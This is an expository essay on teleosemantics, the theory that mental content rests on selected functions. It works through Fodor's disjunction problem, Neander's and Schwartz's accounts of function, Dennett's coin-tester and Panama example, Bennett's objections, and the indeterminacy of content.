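# Teleosemantics: how selection history fixes what a mental state is for

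## What does it mean to say that a mental state is for something?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories of how mental states come to be about things. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a term Franz Brentano revived in 1874. Teleosemanticists hold that what a state is about depends at least partly on functions, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. Most of them add that functions depend on what natural selection, or some process like it, favoured in the past. Their motive is naturalistic, because if aboutness rests on functions, and functions are historical facts, then an account of nature need not treat aboutness as basic.

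A state's content is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case, and it determines the conditions under which the state is correct. The belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days. If its content were instead that today is hot, it could be false on a sunny day in January. A state misrepresents when it occurs and what it presents is not so. Many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation, since a state that could never be wrong about the weather would hardly count as a belief about the weather. A full theory would explain both why some states have content at all and why a given state has one content rather than another. Writers on teleosemantics have worked mostly on the second question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). They usually offer their theories as accounts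 of what mental states are, much as chemists offer an account of what water is. So it is no objection that Bill can know that Mavis thinks it is Tuesday without thinking about the functions of her brain.

### Why causes alone leave no room for error

Suppose Joan sees a small fox in the garden and comes to believe that there is a cat out there. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an ordinary mistake, but it is surprisingly hard to say in naturalistic terms what makes her belief mistaken.

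What philosophers call the crude causal theory develops the natural idea that Joan's belief is about cats because cats cause beliefs of that type. It holds that a state of type R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. Suppose that until this evening only cats had caused R in Joan, so R meant that a cat was present. This evening a small fox causes R. R can no longer mean that a cat is present, because its cause is not always a cat. But its cause is always either a cat or a small fox, so according to the theory, R means that a cat or a small fox is present. Since there is a small fox in the garden, Joan's belief turns out to be true.

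The same argument works if a badger or a crumpled bag takes the fox's place. The content of R then expands to include that as well, just enough to make Joan right. Every candidate error becomes a correct representation as soon as it happens. Jerry Fodor pressed this difficulty in the 1980s and called it the disjunction problem, because each such case adds another "or" to the content.

Weakening "always" to "usually" does not help much. The share of Joan's R states caused by cats or small foxes is at least as large as the share caused by cats (P(cat or small fox | R) ≥ P(cat | R)). A theorist who looks for the condition that R tracks most reliably will therefore end up with "cat or small fox" again, or with something even broader. The theory needs a way to tell right causes from wrong ones that does more than count them.

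One repair is to fix the content using only situations in which nothing but the right sort of thing can cause the state. At close range and in good light, only cats give Joan the belief that a cat is there, so those situations count and the one with the fox at the end of the garden does not. But we then need to specify which situations count, and "the ones in which Joan recognises cats correctly" presupposes the content that the theory was meant to explain. A teleosemanticist can say instead that they are the situations in which Joan's perceptual system does what it is for. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, agrees with Karen Neander that naturalistic theories of representation of all kinds seem to rely at some point on words such as "normal", "proper" or "optimal". If that is right, most of them need an account of function anyway.

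Fred Dretske came to functions from a different starting point, a relation he called indicating. He defined it so strictly that a state indicates a cat only if there really is a cat, which makes misindication impossible. He later proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. Things sometimes fail to perform their functions, so a representation can be wrong. This ability to explain error is the approach's main attraction. In *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (1998) credits such theories with an advantage over their naturalistic rivals in explaining error and unreliable representation. He also notes the drawback that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts.

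### Selected effects

The repair works only if a thing can have a function it is failing to carry out, and whether that is possible depends on what functions are.

Most current answers descend from a 1973 article by Larry Wright, which Godfrey-Smith credits in *Functions* (1993) with decisively re-orienting the debate. Wright proposed, roughly, that the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the heart's function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but nobody thinks that is why animals have them.

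At face value, the formula is puzzling because it has an effect explaining its own cause. Garson's example is the zebra. Biologists hold that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies (tsetse flies seem to avoid landing on striped surfaces). But stripes can deter flies only once they exist, so it is unclear how deterring flies could explain why zebras have them. Distinguishing today's stripes from earlier ones resolves the puzzle. Stripes kept flies off past zebras, striped zebras out-reproduced plainer ones for that reason, and so there are striped zebras now. The effects that explain today's stripes came before those stripes. They do not explain everything about them, and Garson claims only that they are part of the causal explanation.

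Neander (1991) gives the best-known precise version in *Functions as Selected Effects*. A function of an organ is whatever organs of that type did in the creature's ancestors that met two conditions. It increased those ancestors' inclusive fitness, meaning their success in passing on their genes through their own offspring or through relatives they helped, and it caused natural selection to favour the genotype that builds the organ. A useful effect is therefore a function only if it also helps explain why the genes behind the organ spread or stayed. People often shorten the theory to the slogan that a function is what a trait was selected for, and Buller, who surveyed these theories, takes the slogan to abbreviate something like Neander's fuller statement.

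Ancestral hearts pumped blood, made a noise, took up room in the chest and added some weight. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, which is why genes for building such hearts are now widespread. The noise always accompanied the pumping, but a line of animals with silent hearts that pumped equally well would presumably have fared much the same, whereas a line with noisy hearts that did not pump would have died out at once. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart, and the noise is a side effect. Doctors can now detect a faulty valve by listening to the noise, but this does not make the noise a function, because its use in diagnosis is not why genes for building hearts spread.

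The definition does not refer to what an individual organ can do today, so an organ can have a function it is unable to perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, internal damage has left Joe's pineal gland unable to secrete melatonin, the hormone that such glands produce. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because selection favoured the glands of Joe's ancestors for doing so. According to Garson, history determines whether a trait has a function and which one, while the trait's present dispositions determine whether it can perform it. Having a function is like being a sibling or an igneous rock in that it depends on history rather than present properties.

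Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book gave one of the founding statements of teleosemantics, argued in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that non-historical analyses deal badly with items that cannot perform their functions. This was a main reason for her to bring in history. That an item can have a function it fails to perform also matters for the case of Joan and the fox. Joan's ability to recognise cats surely owes a good deal to learning, but most of these writers allow learning to confer functions too. Suppose that her brain acquired and kept the state R because R went with cats. Then R has a cat-related function even on the evening when a fox sets it off, and Joan's belief is false. Causing the state is not enough to make the fox part of its content, because foxes played no part in the explanation of why Joan has a state of that type.

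Philosophers call functions normative, but the theorists discussed here mean only that a thing with a function can malfunction. Saying that Joe's gland is for secreting melatonin, or that Joan's belief is for tracking cats, implies no instruction or obligation. The theorists need this thin sense of "normative" because they want to stay within what the natural sciences can describe, and an unexplained "ought" would fall outside that.

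An old objection to the theory is that William Harvey, who worked out the circulation of the blood in the seventeenth century, knew what hearts are for but knew nothing about natural selection. Millikan and Neander answer it differently. Millikan offers a theoretical definition, a claim about what functions turn out to be, so it doesn't matter what Harvey had in mind, just as people drank water long before anyone knew its composition. Neander thinks conceptual analysis belongs in the philosophy of science, and defends the theory as an analysis of the notion of function that biology needs. The difference does not matter much for teleosemantics, because on both accounts functions depend on actual history, whatever anyone believes about it.

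### Old selection and recent selection

Neander's definition gives wrong answers because it does not limit how far back the relevant selection can lie. The forelimbs of the distant ancestors of penguins and emus spread because they were good for flying. By this definition, penguin flippers and vestigial emu wings would still have the function of flight, and every penguin would have two malfunctioning flippers.

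Traits also pick up new uses. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, collects several examples from the literature. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs some eels use to stun their prey may once have served only to sense it. In most such cases biologists do not know for sure which effect was originally selected for, and even if they found out, that effect might well not be the trait's function now.

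In the early 1990s Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that, in general, the selection that fixes a function has to be recent. Their proposals are called modern-history theories. Even after every member of a species has a trait, harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps weeding them out. The theories appeal to this maintenance selection. On this view, penguin flippers are for swimming rather than flying because penguins with flippers bad for swimming do poorly, while no penguin has lost out recently for being unable to fly.

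Godfrey-Smith says only that the relevant selection must have occurred in "the recent past". Griffiths ties the length of this period to how quickly useless traits decay, as when cave-dwelling species lose their sight. He counts a period as long enough if, given the mutation rate and population size, we would expect the trait to have visibly decayed had it contributed nothing to fitness. A trait that has gone through such a period without being selected for doing F has become a vestige relative to F, though it may keep other functions.

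Most of Schwartz's paper is about a weakness in this fix. Natural selection acts on a trait only if the trait varies, the variation is heritable, and it affects fitness, so even a useful trait may not be under selection. There is reason to expect less variation in the traits that matter most, because selection also favours genetic arrangements that protect vital traits from disruption. Schwartz cites an experiment by Stearns and Kawecki, who introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the more a trait mattered to fitness, the less it varied. If no heritably bad hearts turned up for a while, maintenance selection for pumping would lapse, and a strict modern-history theorist would have to conclude that hearts had lost their function.

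Variation in a trait may also exist but disappear for a reason unrelated to the trait's supposed function. Imagine mutant birds whose feathers are slightly worse both for flying and for keeping in heat. If the chicks die of cold before they leave the nest, selection has removed the mutants, but it has not favoured feathers for flight. Similarly, when researchers bred mice without a gene called Syk to study its role in the immune system, most of the mice died before birth or soon after, apparently because the gene is also needed for blood vessels to develop. The gene seems to have an immune function, but selection may preserve it for a different reason.

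Godfrey-Smith accepted that if traits mostly persist through inertia, many statements about functions are false. Griffiths weakened his definition to require only that selection would have acted if mutations had arisen at the expected rate. That deals with a temporary shortage of mutants, but not with the birds that die of cold. Schwartz's worry is largely about evidence. Biologists seldom have the data to show that recent selection favoured a trait for its familiar use, yet they don't doubt that hearts are for pumping.

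Schwartz's own proposal, the Continuing Usefulness account, sets two conditions for a trait to have the function of doing F. Selection must have favoured the trait for doing F, perhaps long ago, and doing F must recently have contributed importantly to survival and reproduction, whether or not any selection was occurring. Feathers have the function of flight because their structure would be inexplicable if selection had never favoured them for it, and they still keep birds in the air. Naked mole rats' eyes do not have the function of seeing, since no mole rat has recently seen with them. Like Godfrey-Smith, Schwartz leaves "recently" undefined. He also concedes that his account depends on first dividing animals into parts, and that there may be no formal rule for doing so.

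For grounding content in functions, something like Schwartz's version seems preferable to a strict modern-history theory. On the strict theory, the members of a species could stop representing their prey because several generations happened to produce no defective hunters. That would be odd, since nothing would have changed in the animals or in how they caught their food.

### A part's contribution to a system

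Schwartz needs a sense in which feathers "contribute" to survival even when there are no worse feathers for selection to eliminate, and he borrows it from Robert Cummins. In a 1975 article, Cummins complained that earlier writers on functions had assumed without argument, among other things, that one ascribes a function to a thing in order to explain why it is there. On his alternative account, one starts with something a whole system can do and breaks it down into the activities of its parts. A part's function is what it contributes to the activity under analysis, regardless of how the part came to be there. For example, the heart's pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood, so pumping is the heart's function in that analysis.

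This account describes much of what physiologists do, and it lets them identify what the parts of an organism are doing without researching its ancestors. It is also quite permissive. If we are analyzing how a patient's body gives a doctor evidence about the heart valves, the thumping of the heart contributes to that activity and so counts as a function relative to that analysis.

The account has most trouble with breakdown. On the usual reading, a part's function in Cummins's sense is something the part is disposed to do, so a part that loses the disposition also loses the function. Garson considers a kneecap so badly crushed that the leg can no longer extend. If function involves neither history nor a standard, the kneecap has changed shape and now supports different activities, but it does not malfunction. On the selected-effects theory, the same kneecap has a function that it cannot perform.

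Some sympathisers with Cummins reply that biology can do without a naturalistic notion of malfunction. Others say that malfunction is statistically unusual functioning, so that the crushed kneecap malfunctions because it falls short of what kneecaps typically do. But rarity alone does not reliably indicate malfunction. About one in a hundred male ruffs, a wading bird, looks like a female, and Garson points out that the features of these birds still have functions. A defender of the statistical view might treat the rare males as a separate reference class, but would then need to explain why birds with a damaged gland should not get their own class too. Garson also argues that the supposedly ahistorical theories all covertly rely on history. Conley (2025) replies in *Functions and History* that Garson's argument rests on a misinterpretation.

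Biologists may not have to choose between the two approaches. Griffiths combined them in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, suggesting that a trait's proper functions are those one would assign to it, in Cummins's manner, when explaining the fitness of the creature's ancestors. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate use both a minimal notion of function and one that includes a standard of normal operation, and that neither is quite the notion Cummins defined.

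A teleosemanticist has less room for compromise, because teleosemantics explains misrepresentation in terms of malfunction. Without malfunction, the problem about the fox returns. On Cummins's account, the part of Joan's brain that produces R contributes to whatever Joan's visual system does, which includes producing R in response to small foxes. An analyst could count the response to the fox as a failure by choosing to analyse the capacity to recognise cats, but then the analyst's interest would set the standard. An interest is a mental state with content, so a theory that relied on it would be explaining content by means of content. This circularity, more than any doubt about physiology, has led most teleosemanticists to selected effects.

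### The frog

A trait's selection history can fit several accounts of what the trait is for, and the standard example is the frog that snaps at flies. A frog's visual system reacts to small, dark, moving things, and the frog darts out its tongue at them. Suppose that in the ancestral pond such things were nearly always flies, and that the flies nourished the frogs that caught them. The targets that helped those frogs survive then fit three descriptions. They were food, which is the reward-relevant class, the things whose presence made snapping beneficial. They were flies, which are the historical subclass, the narrower kind that actually provided the benefit. They were also small, dark and moving, and all such things form the trigger class, which sets off the mechanism. If the frog's inner state means that food is present, a snap at a passing pellet is an error and a snap at a small edible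 beetle is correct. If the state means that a fly is present, both snaps are errors, but a snap at a fly too diseased to nourish anything, which was an error on the food reading, is correct. If it means only that something small, dark and moving is present, all of these snaps are correct, and errors are limited to cases like the brain-damaged frogs, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. The trigger class doesn't contain all of the other two, since a motionless fly is food for a frog but doesn't trigger a snap.

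## What does the vending machine case show about function and error?

Nobody designed the frog, so we can't ask a designer which of the three classes its visual system is for detecting. In chapter 8 of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett studied the same problem in a device that people did design, the coin tester in a soft-drink machine.

Dennett calls the coin tester a two-bitser, after "two bits," American slang for a quarter. An American firm builds it to accept US quarters and reject everything else. When someone puts in a quarter, the tester normally goes into a physical state Dennett labels Q, and the machine takes the coin. Dennett says Q "means" that a genuine US quarter is here now. The scare quotes are his, and his opponents agree that such talk is only loose when applied to a device like this.

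Certain slugs, which Dennett calls objects of kind K, happen to have the right physical properties to put the two-bitser into Q as reliably as quarters do. The two-bitser also sometimes fails to go into Q when someone inserts a good quarter. If slugs of kind K became common, the owners would pay for a more sensitive tester. Forgers would then make better slugs, and eventually a further improvement would cost more than the fraud it prevented. Owners who lose only a little money to slugs are wise to keep a crude tester.

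We could describe this device as a quarter detector that sometimes makes mistakes, or as a detector of quarters and slugs that makes far fewer. Nothing in the mechanism favors either description, because it responds to both objects in the same way. The same problem arose with Joan and the fox. Dennett thinks it is easy to solve for the machine, because the people who design, build, own and use the tester want it to detect quarters. Relative to their intentions, Q is correct when a quarter causes it and mistaken when a slug does.

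### The first coin in Panama

Dennett reports, citing a coin dealer, that American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. Anyone can tell the two coins apart by their designs and writing, but a standard vending machine can't, because they have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material.

Suppose that a two-bitser, a device built to detect US quarters, is installed in a drinks machine in Panama to accept quarter-balboas. Dennett holds that its mistakes are now different, because accepting a US quarter is an error there, as accepting a quarter-balboa was in the United States. The physical state he called Q now means that a quarter-balboa is here, so he renames it QB. Yet nothing inside the device has changed, and examining how it works now would not distinguish it from a tester that the Panamanian government had ordered for its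 own coins.

The difficult case is the first quarter-balboa inserted after the machine has spent ten years in the United States. Either the machine has correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or, because of its past use, it has mistaken the coin for a quarter. Dennett imagines fitting the machine with a counter that reads 1,435,792 when it leaves the United States and is never reset. The counter records the machine's past, but it is hard to see why that should determine what its next state means.

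Dennett, following Millikan, argues that the answer depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is now its function, and its first response is correct whatever the counter reads. If someone sent it by mistake, or it arrived by coincidence, its first response means nothing. But if the local people saw at once that it was useful and started using it, its states would count as QB from then on.

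The verdict on deliberate choice fits the selected-effects theory well, since the tester is in that machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, but the verdict on accidental arrival fits less well. Joe's damaged pineal gland kept its function because the damage did not change the history of such glands. By the same reasoning, a misdirected two-bitser still has the function of detecting quarters, because people built it to do that, and accepting its first quarter-balboa is an error. Dennett may think an artefact loses its function when nobody uses it for its old purpose, but that would be an additional principle, which selected-effects theorists do not apply to organs.

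The table gives the verdicts. Dennett states his view of accidental arrival only for the first quarter-balboa, and the other entries in that column extend his reasoning. The last column is based on a different assumption about function, that the tester was always for detecting coins worth 25 cents to its owner in the place where it stands.

| What happens | In the US | In Panama, after someone chose it for quarter-balboas | In Panama by accident, before anyone adopts it | If the state means "coin worth 25 cents to the owner here" |
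|---|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts a US quarter | Correct | Error | Means nothing | Correct in both countries |
| It accepts a quarter-balboa | Error | Correct | Means nothing | Error in the US, correct in Panama |
| It accepts a slug of kind K | Error | Error | Means nothing | Error in both countries |
| It wrongly rejects a coin | Failure, if the coin is a quarter | Failure, if the coin is a quarter-balboa | No failure, as it has no job yet | Failure, if the coin is good money there |

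Rejecting a good coin is a failure but not, strictly, a misrepresentation, because Q does not occur. (If the tester had a separate state meaning "no quarter here", that state would be false.) Accepting a slug is therefore the closer parallel to Joan's false belief.

In the last column, the first quarter-balboa is correct without any new selection, regardless of how the machine reached Panama. This description of the tester is natural because the American owners presumably wanted quarters for the money. It implies that the tester has always had the same function and that the move changed only which coins satisfy it. Dennett's account, in which one function replaces another, assumes that the original function was specifically about US quarters.

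The three classes from the frog case also apply here. The reward-relevant class is coins worth 25 cents to the owner. The historical subclass is US quarters, the coins that brought in the money for ten years. The trigger class is every disc with the right weight, thickness, diameter and material, which includes quarters, quarter-balboas and slugs of kind K. In the United States, nearly every coin that was worth 25 cents to the owner and set off the tester was a US quarter, so we couldn't tell from ten years' takings whether the tester was for detecting quarters or money. The quarter-balboa separates the two because it is worth 25 cents in Panama but is not a US quarter. If the tester were for detecting the trigger class, everything it accepted in either country would be correct, including slugs. The same question would arise if a frog were moved from a pond full of flies to one full of edible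 beetles and snapped for the first time. With the machine, we can at least ask the engineers what they intended, though they may never have thought about foreign coins.

Dennett is probably wrong about the money, because a Panamanian drinks seller would have little reason to treat a US quarter as a slug. The Superintendency of Banks of Panama's *Circular No. 035-2000* (2000) quotes article 1171 of the country's Fiscal Code, which makes the US dollar and its "multiples and divisions" legal tender at face value, on the same footing as Panamanian currency. Those divisions would seem to include the quarter. Galindo's *Nuestro curioso y singular régimen monetario* (2021) traces the dollar's legal status in Panama to an exchange of notes and a law of June 1904, which made the dollar equal to one balboa, so the arrangement was old when Dennett wrote.

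This undermines the example but not Dennett's point, which requires only two coins that the tester cannot tell apart and an owner who wants only one of them. The example would work if the owner collected quarter-balboas, or if the two countries refused each other's money. But the actual law does make the last column more attractive, because a Panamanian owner who wants 25 cents has no reason to prefer either coin.

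### Is the machine too simple?

Jonathan Bennett largely shared Dennett's approach to the mind but thought the vending machine was a bad example. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he points out that selection history concerns the origins of an animal and its behaviour, whereas what the owners want the machine to do has nothing to do with its origins. The machine's correct responses can therefore become errors during its working life, a change that evolution could not make in an individual animal.

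Bennett is right about individual animals, but Dennett's comparison works better for lineages. A wrist bone in the panda's ancestors became a sort of thumb in the panda, and Dennett thinks an innate representation could likewise change its meaning over generations in a new environment. Bennett's objection is also weaker against the franchise-holder than against owners in general. The franchise-holder's choice comes before the first coin and explains why the tester is in that machine. That makes the choice part of the tester's history, unlike an owner's passing wish.

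Bennett puts more weight on the machine's simplicity. He thinks we are entitled to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, which he calls the unity condition. Suppose an animal runs, swims, climbs or digs in response to various smells and sounds, and the only thing these actions have in common is that they tend to get it food. Then we have a reason to say it wants food and thinks it can get some. We have no such reason for a sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, because we can describe everything it does in terms of stimulus and response. The coin tester is like the sea creature. If we find no basis for calling some of the coin tester's states errors, we can say it makes no errors, and this implies nothing about animals with more complex behaviour.

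On Bennett's view, the machine also lacks a goal. A thermostat acts to bring about a certain temperature, but a vending machine does nothing to get coins into itself. If its goal were to get rid of bottles, any object that made it release one would serve that goal, so again there would be no errors.

Bennett also denies that we need evolution to attribute error. Consider an animal that snaps up flies and occasionally takes a windblown piece of bark about the size and shape of a fly. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong. We could also say that it always thinks it is getting a fly or a piece of bark, or something small and dark, and is never wrong. Bennett accepts that the animal's evolutionary history might help us choose, but he would look first at the rest of its behaviour. If it also gets flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat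 bark, that is evidence that its goal is flies and that it was mistaken about the bark. People attributed beliefs to animals long before anyone had a theory of evolution, presumably relying on evidence of this sort.

Dennett explained in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), his reply to Bennett and another critic, that he had kept the example simple on purpose, so that everyone would agree there is no deep fact about which of the device's responses are errors. Those who believe there are such facts in more complicated cases then have to say which complication makes the difference. He doubts that the unity condition identifies it, because theorists may disagree about whether something is a unifying concept or shorthand for a list of separate reflexes.

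Bennett's method seems able to exclude the bark, and so part of the trigger class. It is less clear whether it can separate the reward-relevant class from the historical subclass. If flies are the only food the animal has ever met, all its ways of getting flies are also ways of getting food, and we cannot tell which it is after by observing more of them. This would not trouble Bennett, because he agrees with Dennett that the content of an animal's thoughts may often not be fully determinate.

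### Original and derived intentionality

Dennett first proposed the vending machine case to Jerry Fodor and other philosophers while they were discussing a draft of Fodor's. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant because John Searle was right about artefacts. Searle held that human minds have original intentionality, which is meaning that a thing has in its own right, and that artefacts have only derived intentionality, which is meaning that a thing has only through its makers or users. An encyclopedia, for example, contains information only because people write it and consult it for that purpose. If we put its text into a computer that answers typed questions, we still seem to have only a more convenient tool.

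Dretske took the same view of artefacts. When a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, the ring does not indicate, in his strict sense, that anyone is pressing the button. It is supposed to indicate this, and so can be in error, only because people installed the bell for that purpose. If they had wanted it for something else, it would have meant something else. Dretske wanted an account of mental states whose functions do not depend on anybody's purposes, and he later looked for it in learning.

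Dennett challenges the contrast between minds and artefacts with the case of Jones, who looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Dennett then moves Jones to Twin Earth, a near-duplicate of our planet that Hilary Putnam invented for his thought experiments. In Dennett's version, it has schmorses instead of horses, and only trained biologists with special apparatus can tell the difference. The inhabitants call schmorses "horses", so we can't settle what Jones is thinking from his words. When he sees his first schmorse, he may falsely believe that it is a horse, or he may correctly believe, for the first time, that he is seeing a schmorse.

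Fodor, Searle and Dretske would insist that there is a fact about which of these Jones believes, however hard it may be to find out, though they could allow that the journey has left him in neither state. Dennett thinks that Jones is a more complex two-bitser, and that the same sort of thing settles the meaning of his state as settles the meaning of Q. The last column of the table also has a counterpart here, since Jones is right on both planets if his state was about horse-like animals all along. Most people are probably less relaxed about Jones than about the coin tester, and Dennett challenges them to justify the difference.

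Dennett's main argument concerns a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to provide them. A fixed installation on a well-supplied site could not move if someone decided to build a freeway there, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. Because you will be unconscious, the robot has to find its own energy and foresee dangers, and it may have to compete or form alliances with robots that other people have built for the same purpose. It works out its own subsidiary goals, monitors its internal states and reports on what they mean. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you.

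If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, then this robot has only derived intentionality, however clever it is. Dennett then cites Richard Dawkins's description of living things as "survival machines" for their genes. On that description, we serve our genes roughly as the robot serves the sleeper. Anyone who denies that the robot has original intentionality because it exists to serve another's interests should therefore deny that we have it too. Anyone who grants that the robot has original intentionality gives up the claim that artefacts can have only the derived kind.

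The natural objection to comparing the sleeper with genes is that the sleeper thinks and plans and genes do not. Dennett agrees that genes are too stupid to design anything. He gives the role of designer to natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing, but still favours some designs for reasons we can identify afterwards. He concludes that our intentionality derives from natural selection, and that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of natural selection.

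But "derived" seems to have changed its meaning during the argument. The two-bitser gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts about quarters, whereas natural selection has no thoughts. Bennett distinguishes two claims that Dennett tends to run together. One is that what an animal believes depends partly on its relations to its environment. The other is that its beliefs get their content from the intentionality, or near-intentionality, of something else. Bennett accepts the first claim but is not convinced of the second.

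"Original" and "intrinsic" mean different things, though these writers often use them interchangeably. Content is intrinsic if it depends only on what is inside the thing that has it, and original if no maker or user has supplied it. A teleosemanticist can say that the content of the frog's state is original, because nobody gave it to frogs, but not intrinsic, because it depends on their history. The trip to Panama is good evidence that the meaning of the tester's state is not intrinsic, but much weaker evidence that our own thoughts get their meaning from something else.

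*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds a similar lack of clarity in another of Dennett's essays, "The Myth of Original Intentionality". According to the paper, Dennett appears to argue that humans lack original intentionality and have only derived intentionality, that the two do not differ, and that original intentionality does not exist. The paper argues that he establishes none of this for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to combine, because if original and derived intentionality do not differ, it makes little sense to say that we have only the derived kind.

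### Is natural selection enough like a designer?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that Dennett's parallel between us and computers rests on a misunderstanding of how natural selection works. A programmer's design explains a computer's intentionality. If ours is derived in the same way, natural selection must at least partly explain why we have the minds we have.

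Some philosophers of biology deny that selection can explain why an individual has the traits it does. Elliott Sober argued that selection only eliminates. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait that her brother lacks. He dies young, while she survives and has a daughter with the same trait. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and because she inherited it, and she would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Neander replied that selection can help explain an individual's traits when it is cumulative, so that changes build up over generations. Nanay does not try to settle the matter, but he points out that Dennett's argument depends on a controversial answer to it.

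Nanay's other objection would apply even if Neander were right. Plenty of things have outside causes without being derived. Nanay says that his shirt is white partly because he managed not to drip coffee on it that morning, and nobody would call its colour derived. For an artefact, the connection between design and function is closer. Someone designed the corkscrew to open bottles, and that is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function, even if nobody present knows how to use it.

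To explain a heart's function, we have to appeal to what selection favoured ancestral hearts for. This works only if your heart is of the same type as the ancestral ones, and Nanay asks what makes it so. We can't define hearts as the things whose function is to pump, because their function is what we are trying to explain. We can't define them by shape or structure either, because a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart.

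That leaves descent, or more exactly the copying of the genes that build the organ. But an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg are connected by descent, and they belong to different types. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't solve the problem, because we put the eagle's eye and the amphibian's eye in one type, although they are just as far apart in time as the wing and the foreleg. According to Nanay, the only difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing, but came to favour forelimbs for something new. We then have to know what a trait is for before we can say which ancestors are recent enough to count, so the explanation is circular. He concludes that our intentionality is not derived in the sense in which a computer's is, but adds that this does not show that computers cannot think.

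If this argument succeeds, it threatens most of teleosemantics as well as Dennett's account, because Neander's definition of function also refers to what organs of a given type did in a creature's ancestors. But there seems to be a way out. We can work out when selection on forelimbs changed by asking which ancestral animals left more offspring than others, and why. Because these questions are about the ancestors, we can answer them without first assigning a function to this eagle's wing. The wing descends from earlier forelimbs, and the changes in selection divide that line of descent into stretches. This avoids the circle only if we can say what selection favoured the forelimbs for in each stretch, and more than one answer to the corresponding question fits the coin tester's ten years in the United States.

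### What a symmetry detector is for

Later in the chapter, Dennett advises relying less on history and more on what a thing is good at. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Likewise, the franchise-holder who chose the two-bitser may have been a fool. If we follow this advice, it is hard to see why the verdict should depend on whether the machine was sent to Panama deliberately or arrived by accident, since the tester does the same work for the same people either way. Dennett is therefore further from the selected-effects theory than his verdict on the first quarter-balboa suggests.

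He applies this thinking to animals with an example from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many creatures, from fish to human beings, have special visual machinery that responds to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. A cautious description of its signal is that there is a vertically symmetrical pattern on the retina. Braitenberg asked why so many animals should need to know that. Before there were church facades and suspension bridges, almost nothing in the landscape had this symmetry except another animal, mainly when it faced the viewer. So the signal means, roughly, that someone is looking at you. This would explain why the detector normally makes an animal turn towards the pattern, and why a fish also prepares to flee.

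Dretske was wary of reading so much into a signal, but he also wrote that animals could not survive unless their sensory states carried rich information about things like predators and prey. Dennett replies that by Dretske's own strict standard the symmetry detector carries information only about symmetry, and that animals can survive perfectly well with devices this crude. An engineer designing a predator detector for a fish might well choose it over a slower, more accurate one and accept some false alarms in exchange for speed, much as the owners of drinks machines accept a few slugs.

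A symmetrical rock is a false alarm only if the signal is about other animals. If the signal is about symmetry, the rock sets it off correctly. Even if it is about other animals, the one staring at the fish may be a predator, a rival or a possible mate, and the fish benefits from noticing all of them. A mate sets off a false alarm if we call the device a predator detector, but not if we call it a detector of any animal looking at the fish. Dennett doubts that there has to be one correct description. The device's past usefulness does not obviously favour either.

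## Why does one selection history fit several descriptions of a function?

The fish's symmetry detector and the frog's visual system both raise the indeterminacy problem, the objection that a history of selection does not single out one function, and so does not single out one content. The problem includes three difficulties that are easy to confuse. First, the same prey may have several properties, as when a fly is also small and dark. Second, a trait may have a series of effects that each helped it spread. Third, a chain of causes runs from the prey to the state in the frog's brain, and the state might represent any link in it.

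### Properties that always occur together

Fodor presented the problem of co-occurring properties in 1990 with a deliberately unrealistic example about a frog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumed that all the flies in the frog's surroundings are small, dark, moving things, and that all the small, dark, moving things there are flies. Philosophers call two properties coextensive when everything that has either one also has the other.

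In Fodor's pond, whenever a frog snapped at a fly, it also snapped at a small, dark, moving thing. Both descriptions cover the same snaps and the same meals, so if snapping at flies was adaptive, snapping at small, dark, moving things was equally adaptive. The selection history therefore fits either description of what the detector is for. We could pick one, but if our choice fixed what the frog's state is about, we would again be explaining content by means of content.

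### Effects that lead to further effects

Neander (1995) gives the example of a population of antelopes in which an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, became common. The altered haemoglobin increased the animals' oxygen uptake, which allowed them to move to higher ground with richer summer pasture. Better food made them more resistant to disease, more vigorous in avoiding predators and more attractive to mates, so they survived and reproduced more successfully. All of these effects helped the altered haemoglobin to spread, so on the selected-effects theory each is a candidate for its function.

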